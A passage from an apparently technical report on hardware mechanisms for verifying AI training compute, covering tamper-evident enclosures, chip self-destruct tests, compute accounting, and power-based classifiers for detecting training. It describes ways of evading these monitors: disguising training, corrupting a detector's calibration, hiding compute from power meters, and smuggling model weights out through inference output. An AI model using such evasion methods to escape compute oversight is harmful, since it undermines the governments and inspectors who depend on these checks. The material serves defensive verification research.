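2. It turns the measurements into a key, uses this key to encrypt its signing key and other important data, and then deletes it.
3. Each time the device starts, it measures the wall again, recreates the key and decrypts the data.
4. While running, it keeps monitoring the wall, and erases the key and the decrypted data if the readings change.

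A hole drilled while the power is off changes the measurements, so the device can't recreate the key. This protects the data without a battery.

Researchers have worked on such enclosures for years. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers* (2019) deals with covers for whole circuit boards, which, unlike smart cards, can't rely on protection inside a single chip. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites several earlier designs, including a battery-free envelope from 2018.

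This approach has three limitations. Recreating the key can take seconds, but the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds, so it also needs active sensors. When the device uses the key, the key has to pass through ordinary circuits, where a good enough probe could read it. Finally, losing the key doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator. If the PUF protects firmware that the chip needs to run, an attacker could get the same firmware elsewhere, perhaps from one dishonest employee of the manufacturer, and use it on every chip.

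### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing keys is enough for verification, provided that the other devices can detect this. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it.

Enforcement also requires a way to disable the chip. There are several options:

- Erase the key or calibration data that the chip needs to start. This is the gentlest option, but it fails if the attacker can get a copy.
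- Discharge capacitors into the chip at a voltage it can't survive. This needs few changes to existing hardware and could suit a retrofit.
- Permanently change thousands or millions of tiny antifuses spread through the chip. (An antifuse starts as an open circuit and closes for good when it receives a high voltage.) This would be hard to reverse, but the chipmaker has to design it in.
- Physically destroy the silicon. This doesn't depend on secrecy, but it creates safety problems for people who ship and handle the hardware.

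In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the detection and response system is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker or hostile government might destroy an entire data centre with one message. The separation also means that the guarantee processor can't trigger destruction when a job breaks a training cap. It has to stop the job by other means, and the destructive response is only for attempts to break in.

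False alarms are the main drawback of a destructive response. If each of 16,000 accelerators had one false alarm per century, the cluster would have 160 a year, or about three a week. The operator would have to replace the affected chips if the response destroyed them, or stop using them until somebody inspected them and issued new keys if it erased their keys. If all 72 accelerators in a rack shared one enclosure, a single false alarm could disable them all.

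A builder could reduce the damage by having the device erase its keys at the first sign of tampering and destroy the chip only when several sensors detect it. But the device can't wait long for more evidence, because the attacker could disable the self-destruct mechanism first.

### What small security modules can teach

Builders can start from existing cryptographic modules, small computers designed to resist physical attack. Banks and governments keep important keys in them. A US standard called FIPS 140 rates these modules from level 1 to level 4. The hardware company Design SHIFT quotes the FIPS 140-2 definition of level 4, which requires a "complete envelope of protection" around the module. The module must have a very high probability of detecting a break-in from any direction, and must then immediately erase its unencrypted secrets.

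Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with this rating in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The two companies publish little about how their protection works, so outsiders can't tell whether the devices are strong, or whether people able to break them haven't tried or have done so without disclosing it.

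These modules show that a commercial product can detect a breach and erase its keys, so that claim is at the commercial grade on the evidence scale. The claim doesn't apply to AI accelerators, for several reasons.

A module produces little heat, so it can sit inside a continuous wrapping, but an accelerator needs openings for coolant and for cables that carry terabytes of data. An owner may have tens of thousands of accelerators, so a false-alarm rate that a bank would hardly notice in its modules would cause problems every week. Level 4 requires a module to erase its secrets but not to make its processor useless. That is enough for a device that is valuable only for its keys, but most of an accelerator's value is its ability to compute.

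*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes a similar point about academic research, much of which concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. It recommends testing the existing methods on AI hardware, or on FPGAs if chipmakers won't cooperate.

### Protection on the chip itself

The closest recent product is from AMD. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reported in November that AMD had bonded a sensor die over the entire back of a processor. If someone removes or tampers with the sensor, the processor won't start. AMD says this is the first product based on an FPGA or adaptive chip with built-in protection against attacks from the back.

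A chip's circuits are often easiest to reach from the back, which is also the side that touches the cooler. AMD's design puts silicon in the path of the heat, which the earlier calculation suggests is far better than plastic. But the Versal chip is for edge devices and produces much less heat than a B200, so AMD hasn't shown that the method would work on a large accelerator.

It may be useful sooner for the guarantee processor. AMD intends the chips partly for data-centre networking, and a programmable chip with its own tamper protection would be a reasonable basis for the network-card interlock described earlier. The accelerator behind it would still need a separate enclosure.

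A team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, one of the universities in the 2024 grant round, has tested a way for one chip to check its neighbours. In *ChipletQuake* (April 2025), Monfared, Safa and Tajik used an AMD FPGA with three programmable chiplets on a shared base, called an interposer. The paper doesn't credit the flexHEG grant, so the grant may not have funded the work.

The chiplets share a power supply. One of them, the verifier, switches small circuits on and off at chosen frequencies, which makes the supply voltage fluctuate slightly. Its sensors measure these fluctuations through tiny changes in signal timing. Altering a neighbouring chiplet or the interposer changes the electrical response, and the verifier checks for this change by comparing its measurements with a recording from when the hardware was known to be good.

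To imitate tampering with the interposer, the researchers changed the number of connections between two chiplets from 129 to 133. With 1,000 measurements of each version, the verifier could tell them apart. With 500 measurements, it also detected an inactive malicious circuit hidden in an encryption design. It could also distinguish two layouts of the same design on the farthest chiplet.

This is a good bench test, and the method needs no extra hardware on an FPGA. It could let a guarantee chiplet detect changes to the accelerator next to it. But the researchers made their changes by reprogramming the FPGA, not by cutting into it. An inspector would also need a trustworthy recording for each device, and the method would have to work beside an accelerator whose power use changes constantly.

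No comparable enclosure or sensing result is easy to find from Oregon State University, the University of Southern California or Earendil's Security Layers Project.

### TamperSec

TamperSec is the funded company whose stated product comes closest to a flexHEG enclosure. In the hiring notice mentioned earlier, jonathan h listed sensor layers and conductive traces among the parts an engineer would design. This suggests some kind of mesh, but the notice doesn't describe how the enclosure detects a break, how it responds to one or how it lets heat out.

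TamperSec doesn't appear to have published a design, a test result or product specifications. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) mentions tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators as one approach to verification, but cites the company's website rather than a technical paper.

The grant round's exception for secrecy may explain the lack of published test results, but the public evidence doesn't justify rating the enclosure above a paper design. TamperSec could publish results on heat, false alarms and attempted break-ins without revealing how the sensors work.

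### Eight attempts to destroy a GPU

The P100 tests that Mehmet presented at BSides Las Vegas are the most concrete public work on the response itself. The outcomes varied with the set-up:

- In four trials, the chip was shattered, pulverised or otherwise destroyed.
- In one, it came off the board, with no further damage reported.
- In three, it stayed intact or the effect was absent or unclear.

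The tests show that commercially available explosives can destroy a GPU chip beyond any practical use, but three of the eight attempts achieved little or nothing. The results are consistent with the talk's conclusion that the method works when the set-up is right, but each set-up seems to have been tried only once. To show with 95% confidence that a device works at least 99% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 successful trials in a row.

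The chip that came off the board is a partial failure for a flexHEG because, although it can't run while detached, an attacker might be able to remount it or examine it for secrets. The published results don't include any attempt to recover data from the damaged chips.

A tamper-sensor connection and safety certification are both essential, but were left to future work. Without a sensor, there is no evidence that the response would come in time, and data centres are unlikely to accept explosive hardware that hasn't passed transport and handling tests. Eight trials are far from enough to support the talk's claim that the approach is suitable for "immediate deployment". A voltage-based or antifuse response would be easier to certify, but public tests of either on a data-centre accelerator are hard to find.

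### Whether a state could break in

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. This is a serious objection because states are the adversaries that matter most for a treaty. Unlike software, physical protection also can't rely much on mathematical proof, so an enclosure that resists every attack its designers thought of may still fail against one they missed.

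The usual reply, as in the 2024 funding call, is that opening a few devices is very different from opening thousands. An attacker who needs N devices would pay roughly

total cost = R + N × (c + f × v)

where R is the cost of developing the attack, c the cost of applying it to one device, f the average number of chips destroyed for each success, and v the value of a chip.

Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $50 million, c is $5,000, the attacker destroys one chip for every ten successes, and a chip is worth $30,000. Opening 16,000 devices would cost $178 million, which a determined state could easily afford. If c were $50,000, the total would be about $900 million, nearly twice the value of the chips. A state might find it cheaper to obtain chips without a flexHEG, so the enclosure has to make c high.

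Nobody has published a good estimate of c, the cost of breaking each additional device. Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate and give no figure. This is probably the most important missing number for the whole design, because R matters less as N grows. A difficult attack that technicians can learn to repeat routinely would be much more dangerous than one that needs an expert and a month of work for each device.

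Frequent hardware replacement would help the defender. If owners replace their accelerators every two or three years and each new generation fixes known weaknesses, the attacker has to pay at least part of R again.

Secrecy adds a further burden. If a fraction p of the devices has been altered and inspectors examine n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

assuming that they notice every altered device they examine. Suppose an owner has altered 10,000 of 100,000 accelerators. Checking 50 would reveal the cheating 99.5% of the time. If inspectors notice only one altered device in five, 50 checks would succeed 64% of the time and 200 checks 98% of the time. Inspections can therefore be quite poor and still deter large-scale tampering.

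These checks cost more when the enclosure is larger. Inspectors can take apart 50 single accelerators fairly cheaply. MIRI estimates that destructively inspecting ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars and that, if a tenth of all racks had been altered, inspectors would still find none of the altered ones about a third of the time.

The scale argument doesn't cover attacks that need only a few devices. If ten accelerators out of 100,000 are altered, 200 perfect inspections have a 2% chance of finding one. Ten accelerators can't do much training, but they might hold a valuable secret. For example, if auditors accept a certificate signed by any genuine key, one stolen key could certify a model that thousands of other chips had trained. A sound design would give every device its own key and require compute accounting, so that a false certificate would leave a large amount of computing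 unexplained.

Aarne and Petrie list three ways to compromise the devices: secretly tampering with them in a known data centre, sabotaging their manufacture, and diverting them to a hidden data centre. Random inspections of declared sites wouldn't detect diverted chips, though a register of chips and missing "all OK" signals might. A flaw added in the factory could affect every device without anyone opening an enclosure.

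Inspections no longer matter once a state openly abandons a treaty. Protection then depends on the cost of each attack and the number of chips that the tamper response destroys. The state could also have practised beforehand on a few chips that it had reported as broken. The scale argument is fairly convincing for verification, even with imperfect enclosures, but for enforcement against a state it depends almost entirely on an attack cost that nobody has measured.

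Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries may need to design new tamper protection together. This would let each side check for deliberate weaknesses, but it would also give each side's attackers a full description of the enclosure. Manufacturers currently keep their designs secret to prevent this, which isn't possible when the likely attacker is also one of the designers. A jointly built enclosure would have to be hard to open even for people who know exactly how it works.

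## Checking what a workload did without revealing it

An enclosure can protect a guarantee processor, but the processor still has to check whether a job followed the rules. Developers want to keep much of the evidence secret, including their code, data and weights. Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches, which differ in how much the developer has to disclose or change.

| Approach | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
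|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for human audit | The hardware records the job, and auditors inspect the records | Domestic regulation, or investigations after an incident | Auditors see trade secrets |
| Automatic classification | Software judges the job from signs such as power use | Existing workloads that developers can't easily change | False alarms and disguised workloads |
| Declared compute graph | The developer declares each operation, and the guarantee processor checks the declarations | Exact rules between parties who distrust each other | Volume of data |
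| Restricted framework | Developers can use the accelerator only through approved commands | Standard workloads that rarely change | Lost flexibility |

### Logs and restricted frameworks

For an audit log, the guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. The developer later gives auditors the full snapshots, along with the code and data that account for the changes between them. The hashes prevent the developer from substituting other snapshots. As with the signed logs from trusted execution environments, auditors still have to read the code, and skilled engineers may need a long time to find a forbidden step that somebody has hidden.

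Developers could keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They could also hand the logs over later, when the secrets in them are worth less. Both options postpone the check, so neither can stop a training run that is about to exceed a cap.

A restricted framework gives developers less freedom but requires them to disclose less. It might leave out loops whose length depends on the data, so that the guarantee processor can calculate the size of every job in advance. It might also require developers to enter the number of layers in a model, which makes a limit on model size easy to check. False alarms are rare because developers can't write many of the forbidden jobs.

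The drawback is that a framework with a fixed list of operations would exclude custom low-level software, which developers often write to make models run faster, until somebody approved it. A GPU normally runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one step, such as a matrix multiplication. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) describes an example of custom software that combines the several hundred kernels needed to generate one token (a word or part of a word) into a single "megakernel". Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, but PyTorch wasn't designed to withstand hostile users.

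### Declaring each operation

A compute graph lists, in order, the operations and data transfers that produced a result. An entry might record that the accelerator multiplied two blocks of memory and wrote the answer to a third. The developer can declare the graph before the job starts or add to it while the job runs.

A static graph, which is declared in advance, lets the guarantee processor reject a job before it begins. This works for an ordinary model run for a fixed number of steps, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to different parts of the network depending on the token's content.

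Mathematics limits how well the processor can predict what a program will do by analysing its code. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. If a script trains a model until its error rate falls below 2%, it may be impossible to tell from the code whether this will take 10^25 operations or 10^27.

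A dynamic graph avoids the problem because it records what happened instead of predicting it. The CPU declares each operation as it sends it to the accelerator, so the log contains only the path the program took. To enforce a cap of 10^26, the guarantee processor adds up the operations and halts the job at the limit, which doesn't require predicting when the script would have stopped. But a developer might lose months of work when the job is halted, whereas a static check would have applied the rule on the first day.

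Petrie and Aarne aren't sure how much the theoretical limits matter for ordinary AI workloads. They still consider dynamic graphs the most valuable research target, because these could be more private than audits, harder to fool than classifiers and more flexible than restricted frameworks.

The guarantee processor also has to check that the declarations are true. If the accelerator can be trusted to follow instructions, the processor can do this by reading the kernels the accelerator receives. Otherwise it has to recalculate a random sample of the results, as described earlier.

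There is a shortcut for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, suggest checking random combinations of rows and columns. If the accelerator claims that C = A × B, the processor can choose a random list of numbers r and compare

C × r with A × (B × r)

For matrices with n rows and n columns, this check takes about 6n² operations, while repeating the multiplication takes 2n³. With 8,192 rows, repeating the multiplication takes about 2,700 times as many operations as the check. A wrong answer would almost certainly fail the check, although the processor has to allow for small rounding errors.

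Reading the matrices is then the harder part. At two bytes per number, the three matrices occupy about 400 megabytes. Transferring them over an H100's 128-gigabyte-per-second connection would take about 3 milliseconds, roughly as long as the multiplication itself. If the guarantee processor could use 1% of that bandwidth, it could check about one multiplication in a hundred.

### How large the log would be

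The earlier estimate of 10 kilobytes of log data a second uses Petrie and Aarne's assumption that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce one gigabyte a second, and a million would produce 10 gigabytes, which is more than a solid-state drive can write in that time. Large clusters would therefore have to analyse the graph in pieces, perhaps each time they save the model's weights.

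Ten kernels a second is probably far too low. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model generating text on an H100. Each token took 14.83 milliseconds and about 283 kernels, or about 19,000 kernels a second. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) estimates that starting kernels takes up 29.9% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model, at 5 microseconds each, which implies about 60,000 kernels a second.

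Both figures are for generating one response at a time, which uses many small kernels. Training uses larger ones, but ten a second would still be low. To run only ten a second, an H100 performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would have to spend all its time multiplying square matrices with about 27,000 rows. With 8,192 rows, it would complete about 360 matrix multiplications a second, and a real training run also has many smaller kernels between them.

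| Kernels per second | One accelerator | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as Petrie and Aarne assume | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s | 10 GB/s |
| 360, for large matrix multiplications | 360 KB/s | 36 GB/s | 360 GB/s |
| 19,000, from Chen's measurements | 19 MB/s | 1.9 TB/s | 19 TB/s |
| 60,000, from the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model | 60 MB/s | 6 TB/s | 60 TB/s |

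At Chen's rate, one accelerator would produce about 148 terabytes of logs in three months, compared with 78 gigabytes under the original assumption. But the log would be very repetitive, because the model runs nearly the same kernels for every token. If the guarantee processor stored the sequence once and used 100 bytes to record each repetition, it would need about 7 kilobytes a second.

Compression solves the storage problem, but the processor would still have to compare a new kernel with the stored sequence every 52 microseconds, which may be harder than storing the log. Megakernels would reduce the number of entries, but each entry would have to describe the work of several hundred ordinary kernels.

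### Counting operations across a cluster

A cap on total operations needs much less data, because guarantee processors can keep the totals and discard the details. In the earlier example, a single running total came to 5,000 operations instead of 3,000 because it counted accelerator A's first 2,000 twice. The table shows how separate entries prevent this double counting, with one extra step at the end.

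| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both accelerators restart and get new session IDs | A: 0 | B: 0 |
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends data to B, with its log in front | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends data back, with its log in front | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| A does 500 more operations and sends data to B | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 |

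In the last step, B has an old figure of 2,000 for A, receives a new one of 2,500, and keeps the higher figure. This is correct because a session's count can only rise, so the 2,500 operations already include the first 2,000. The total for B's data is 3,500.

Each entry has a 16-byte session ID and a 12-byte count, so the log for a million accelerators is about 28 megabytes, close to the 30 megabytes mentioned earlier. Sending the whole log over an 800-gigabit network card takes about 0.3 milliseconds, which is a significant delay for a short message but a small one for a large transfer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could shorten the log by combining the counts for a group of accelerators.

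Another problem is that the log goes out before the data, and the accelerator may keep working during the transfer, so the end of the data could reflect operations that the log doesn't count. The guarantee processor can add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. This slightly overstates the total, but the error doesn't grow with each message because the receivers keep the highest figure instead of adding them up.

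The method can also undercount work. Suppose ten accelerators try to write a useful training example and only one succeeds. If the other nine never send anything, their work doesn't appear in the log of the accelerator that receives the example.

Data from outside the cluster falls under the waiting rule described earlier, which would add 27 months to ten runs at the cap. Developers could show that the period had passed by pointing to an old copy of the data's hash on a public blockchain.

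A much shorter delay may be enough to stop a developer from splitting one run between two clusters that train in parallel, because the clusters would have to exchange data constantly. Petrie and Aarne think a few seconds might be enough, and the interlock itself could hold the data for that long.

A service also has to accept new questions from its users, so the rule has to allow small amounts of unexplained data. The guarantee processor would keep a running total of this data to prevent the developer from importing a model piece by piece. With an allowance of one gigabyte a day, for example, importing a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days.

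### Power draw as a measure of operations

The counter depends on an accurate figure from each accelerator, which a power meter on the supply cable might provide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an owner could hide from such a meter.

The difficulty is that operations don't all use the same amount of energy. The amount depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the owner controls. The same reading could therefore come from a small amount of expensive work or a large amount of cheap work. The largest amount of hidden work that fits the energy reading, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

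β = h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ c + ΔP ÷ (c × F)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, and F is its peak speed.

On Nvidia's A100, declared operations used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden ones could use as little as 0.51. Background power was uncertain by 41 watts, and peak speed was 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. With these values, the power readings limit hidden work, β, to about 2.14h + 0.26, where h is the share of time taken by declared work. Hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. Since the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones, this also limits β to 2 × (1 − h). The two limits meet when h is 0.42 and β is 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work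 equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity.

This is a worst case that may be impossible to reach. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity while keeping the total energy the same. Inspectors can lower the bound to about 0.34 if they rerun the declared work, measure its energy and know the clock speed. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. Additional assumptions about the type of hidden work and the background power reduce the bound to 0.059.

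The earlier cluster needs six months to reach 10^26 operations. As a rough guide, an owner who could hide 41% of its capacity would reach the cap secretly in about 15 months, while one who could hide 5.9% would need more than eight years. A power meter is therefore a poor operation counter on its own, but it could support a declared compute graph. The measurements came from one type of GPU and used its built-in power sensor, so an external meter on the power supply could be less precise.

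### Recognising training without seeing the code

Classification has the simpler aim of telling whether an accelerator is training a model at all. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne called for a dataset of permitted and forbidden workloads and for attempts to fool classifiers. Several groups have since produced both.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They sampled the readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and misidentified 3.06% of other work as training. If that false-positive rate held in a data centre with 10,000 accelerators running only inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

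They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It detected every disguise it had trained on, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases, which were new disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. It did better when several GPUs worked together, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised runs, because the GPUs have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for checking frontier training, though the largest test used eight GPUs.

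These results assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, which today's GPUs don't guarantee. Rahman and Tajdari say the method would need protected counters, signed readings and verified monitoring software. A guarantee processor could provide them.

An external sensor avoids some of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other types of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

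Training was easiest to recognise when the GPU updated the model's weights, because this step depends on memory speed and causes a short drop in power. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. After further training, the classifier caught nearly every example of three, but it was less reliable on the fourth until they added a rule to detect the power drop.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner might disguise training as inference by slowing it by 20%. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the classifier still detected most of them. The classifier did better than the warning suggested, although a state could spend far longer than Gargiulo and Kulp did looking for a good disguise.

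Amodo Design, which received the largest grant in the 2024 funding round, hosted the GPU and the sensors. The company now offers this equipment to researchers as a service called Side Channel Cloud. Gargiulo and Kulp don't mention the grant, so it may not have paid for the equipment.

A different method checks whether the accelerator is running an approved job, without trying to identify what else it might be running. Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector review the approved job's code once and record the job's power use. Later, the inspector would need only the power readings, and could investigate any large difference from the recorded power use.

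*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one of Amodo's H200s, possibly the same one, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from approved inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

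Across 16,000 accelerators, that false-alarm rate would mean about 1,800 alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many accelerators raised alarms together, as would probably happen during a large training run. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters on a single GPU, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

The owner could also corrupt the original recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of the approved recordings would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set this threshold made the detector completely miss the hardest hidden run. It raised no extra false alarms, so an inspector would have no warning. Inspectors therefore need to control the recording and regularly test the detector with known examples of training. They also need recordings from several days, because a detector calibrated on a short recording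 from one day flagged 29% of the same approved work on other days.

For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulations. Many GPUs in a training run calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two power readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

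Only one of eight disguises defeated the method, by making extreme changes to the amount of work per step. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and nobody has tested the method on real power data from a large data centre.

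Classifiers may also become less useful as AI changes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that training and inference may come to look more alike, and that models can gain capabilities from extra computing at inference time. Even a perfect training detector wouldn't be enough to enforce a rule about capabilities gained during inference.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the data centre could read detailed logs and report only its verdict. After a false alarm, the developer might be able to reproduce the problem with a harmless job and keep the original job secret. Inspectors could also run better classifiers on old logs, so someone who evaded detection at first could still be caught later. This would deter an adversary who wants to stay hidden, but not one who is willing to cheat openly.

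### Running the work again

If an owner says its accelerators were answering users' questions, an auditor can check by recomputing some of the answers. As with inspections of enclosures, a small random sample is enough. If 1% of the answers were false, an auditor who checked 500 at random would find at least one false answer 99.3% of the time.

Language models complicate this because they choose each token partly at random. The owner can record the seed, the number that determines these choices, so the auditor can repeat them. Even then, small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token.

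In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate whether an honest machine could have produced a given token despite these differences. They wanted to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. They tested four open models. With the largest, which has 30 billion parameters, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the normal information capacity, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. This would slow the theft at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200 days in their example.

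The time needed to export a model depends on how much text the data centre produces. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the attacker controls every answer and that the cluster is running at full capacity, but it shows that a 200-fold reduction isn't enough for a very large service.

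Reproducing answers exactly would close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work showing that inference already gives identical results when the hardware, kernels and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released kernels whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together. To replay a workload, the auditor would need records of these settings and suitable hardware. Exact repetition would take much more computation for training, so the sampled checks described earlier are more practical there.

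The same checks could support compute accounting in a flexHEG by confirming how much of a data centre's capacity went to inference. The auditor doesn't need to read users' questions if the replay runs in a sealed facility that reports only whether the answers match.

The auditor can also use up an accelerator's spare capacity with test calculations. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues designed four tests for cases where the auditor can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The auditor sends a calculation based on a fresh random number and measures how long the answer takes. Some calculations need the GPU's matrix circuits, some fill its memory, and some consist of steps that can't run in parallel. A late answer suggests that the GPU was busy with something else.

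Monfared and colleagues found that competing work produced measurable delays, but they describe the tests as rough indicators, not proofs. The tests also use electricity and computing time that the owner could sell. The researchers work at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which shared a grant in the 2024 round. The project may have resulted from that grant.

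### Fingerprinting all the traffic

To repeat a data centre's work, an auditor needs a record of its inputs and outputs that the owner can't alter later. In a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would create this record without showing the auditor the contents. The device would sit on every connection between the data centre and the outside world.

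The device would work as follows:

1. It rewrites parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as unused fields and freely chosen numbers.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a message through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the owner keeps the original data.
4. The auditor later selects some of the hashes. The owner sends the matching data to a sealed verification facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

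The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The owner can see that only hashes reach the auditor, and the auditor can see that the owner hasn't changed them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. This avoids one of the hardest problems with a guarantee processor, the need to convince rival governments that the same chip has no backdoor.

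Hashes don't hide very short messages. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, an auditor could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash from many packets.

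For 100,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the owner would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, and the auditor up to 200 petabytes of hashes. The owner's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million at early-2026 prices, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes that the service sends each token separately with about 200 bytes of formatting, so a more efficient format would need much less space.

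Cankaya and colleagues built only a simulation in Python, which processed about 39 megabits a second. A typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades. But nobody appears to have combined these parts into the proposed device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

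The design assumes that inspectors can prevent the owner from using any other connection, including radio signals or messages sent through the power lines. It checks only what enters and leaves, so a developer could still train a forbidden model inside and use it there, perhaps to answer a research question whose result fits in a few words. To detect that, inspectors would need to account for the accelerators' computing time or monitor the network between them.

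## Fitting the parts into a working data centre

Engineers have tested guarantee processors, enclosures and workload checks mostly one at a time, and often on a single GPU. A data centre runs thousands of accelerators together, and some of them break every day. Petrie and Aarne consider integration with current hardware and frontier workloads the main uncertainty in building a flexHEG. If integration is easy, a retrofit or firmware update may be enough; otherwise, deployment will have to wait for chipmakers to build the parts into new accelerators.

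### Joining the components

Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into four projects, which cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the compute graph and the automatic checks. Joining the results takes four more steps:

1. Put the guarantee processor and its accelerator inside the enclosure.
2. Run the graph-logging software on the real guarantee processor.
3. Have the automatic checker analyse the resulting graphs, ideally on the guarantee processor too. A separate device could do this, but it would need protection of its own.
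4. Run ordinary frontier workloads on the whole system, at an acceptable speed and with little extra work for developers.

Petrie and Aarne suggest writing the logging software first on an ordinary programmable network card or an FPGA, and leaving security until later. That is a sensible way to start, but a chip that outsiders can audit may be slower than the one used to develop the software.

Engineers would probably seal the enclosure last, regardless of the planned order. They debug new hardware by attaching probes and using test ports, which the enclosure has to prevent. Before sealing it, they would have to close the test ports and then repeat their earlier tests.

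No team appears to have published results from a guarantee processor and a data-centre accelerator working inside one tamper-evident enclosure. Several products and projects have joined other pairs of parts. The security modules that banks use combine a processor with an enclosure that erases keys, but lack an accelerator. AMD's new Versal chips combine programmable logic with a tamper sensor. EQTY Lab has connected signed logs to Blackwell GPUs, but relies on the chips' own security features instead of an independent processor. The researchers who used Amodo's H200s connected an outside power sensor to a classifier, but nothing would stop an owner from moving the sensor. The team in PL Network's directory may have gone further, but its entry gives too little detail to tell.

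### Keeping a large job running

The accelerators in a large training run wait for one another about once a second, so the run goes only as fast as the slowest one. A delay that is negligible on one GPU can therefore waste a lot of computing time across thousands.

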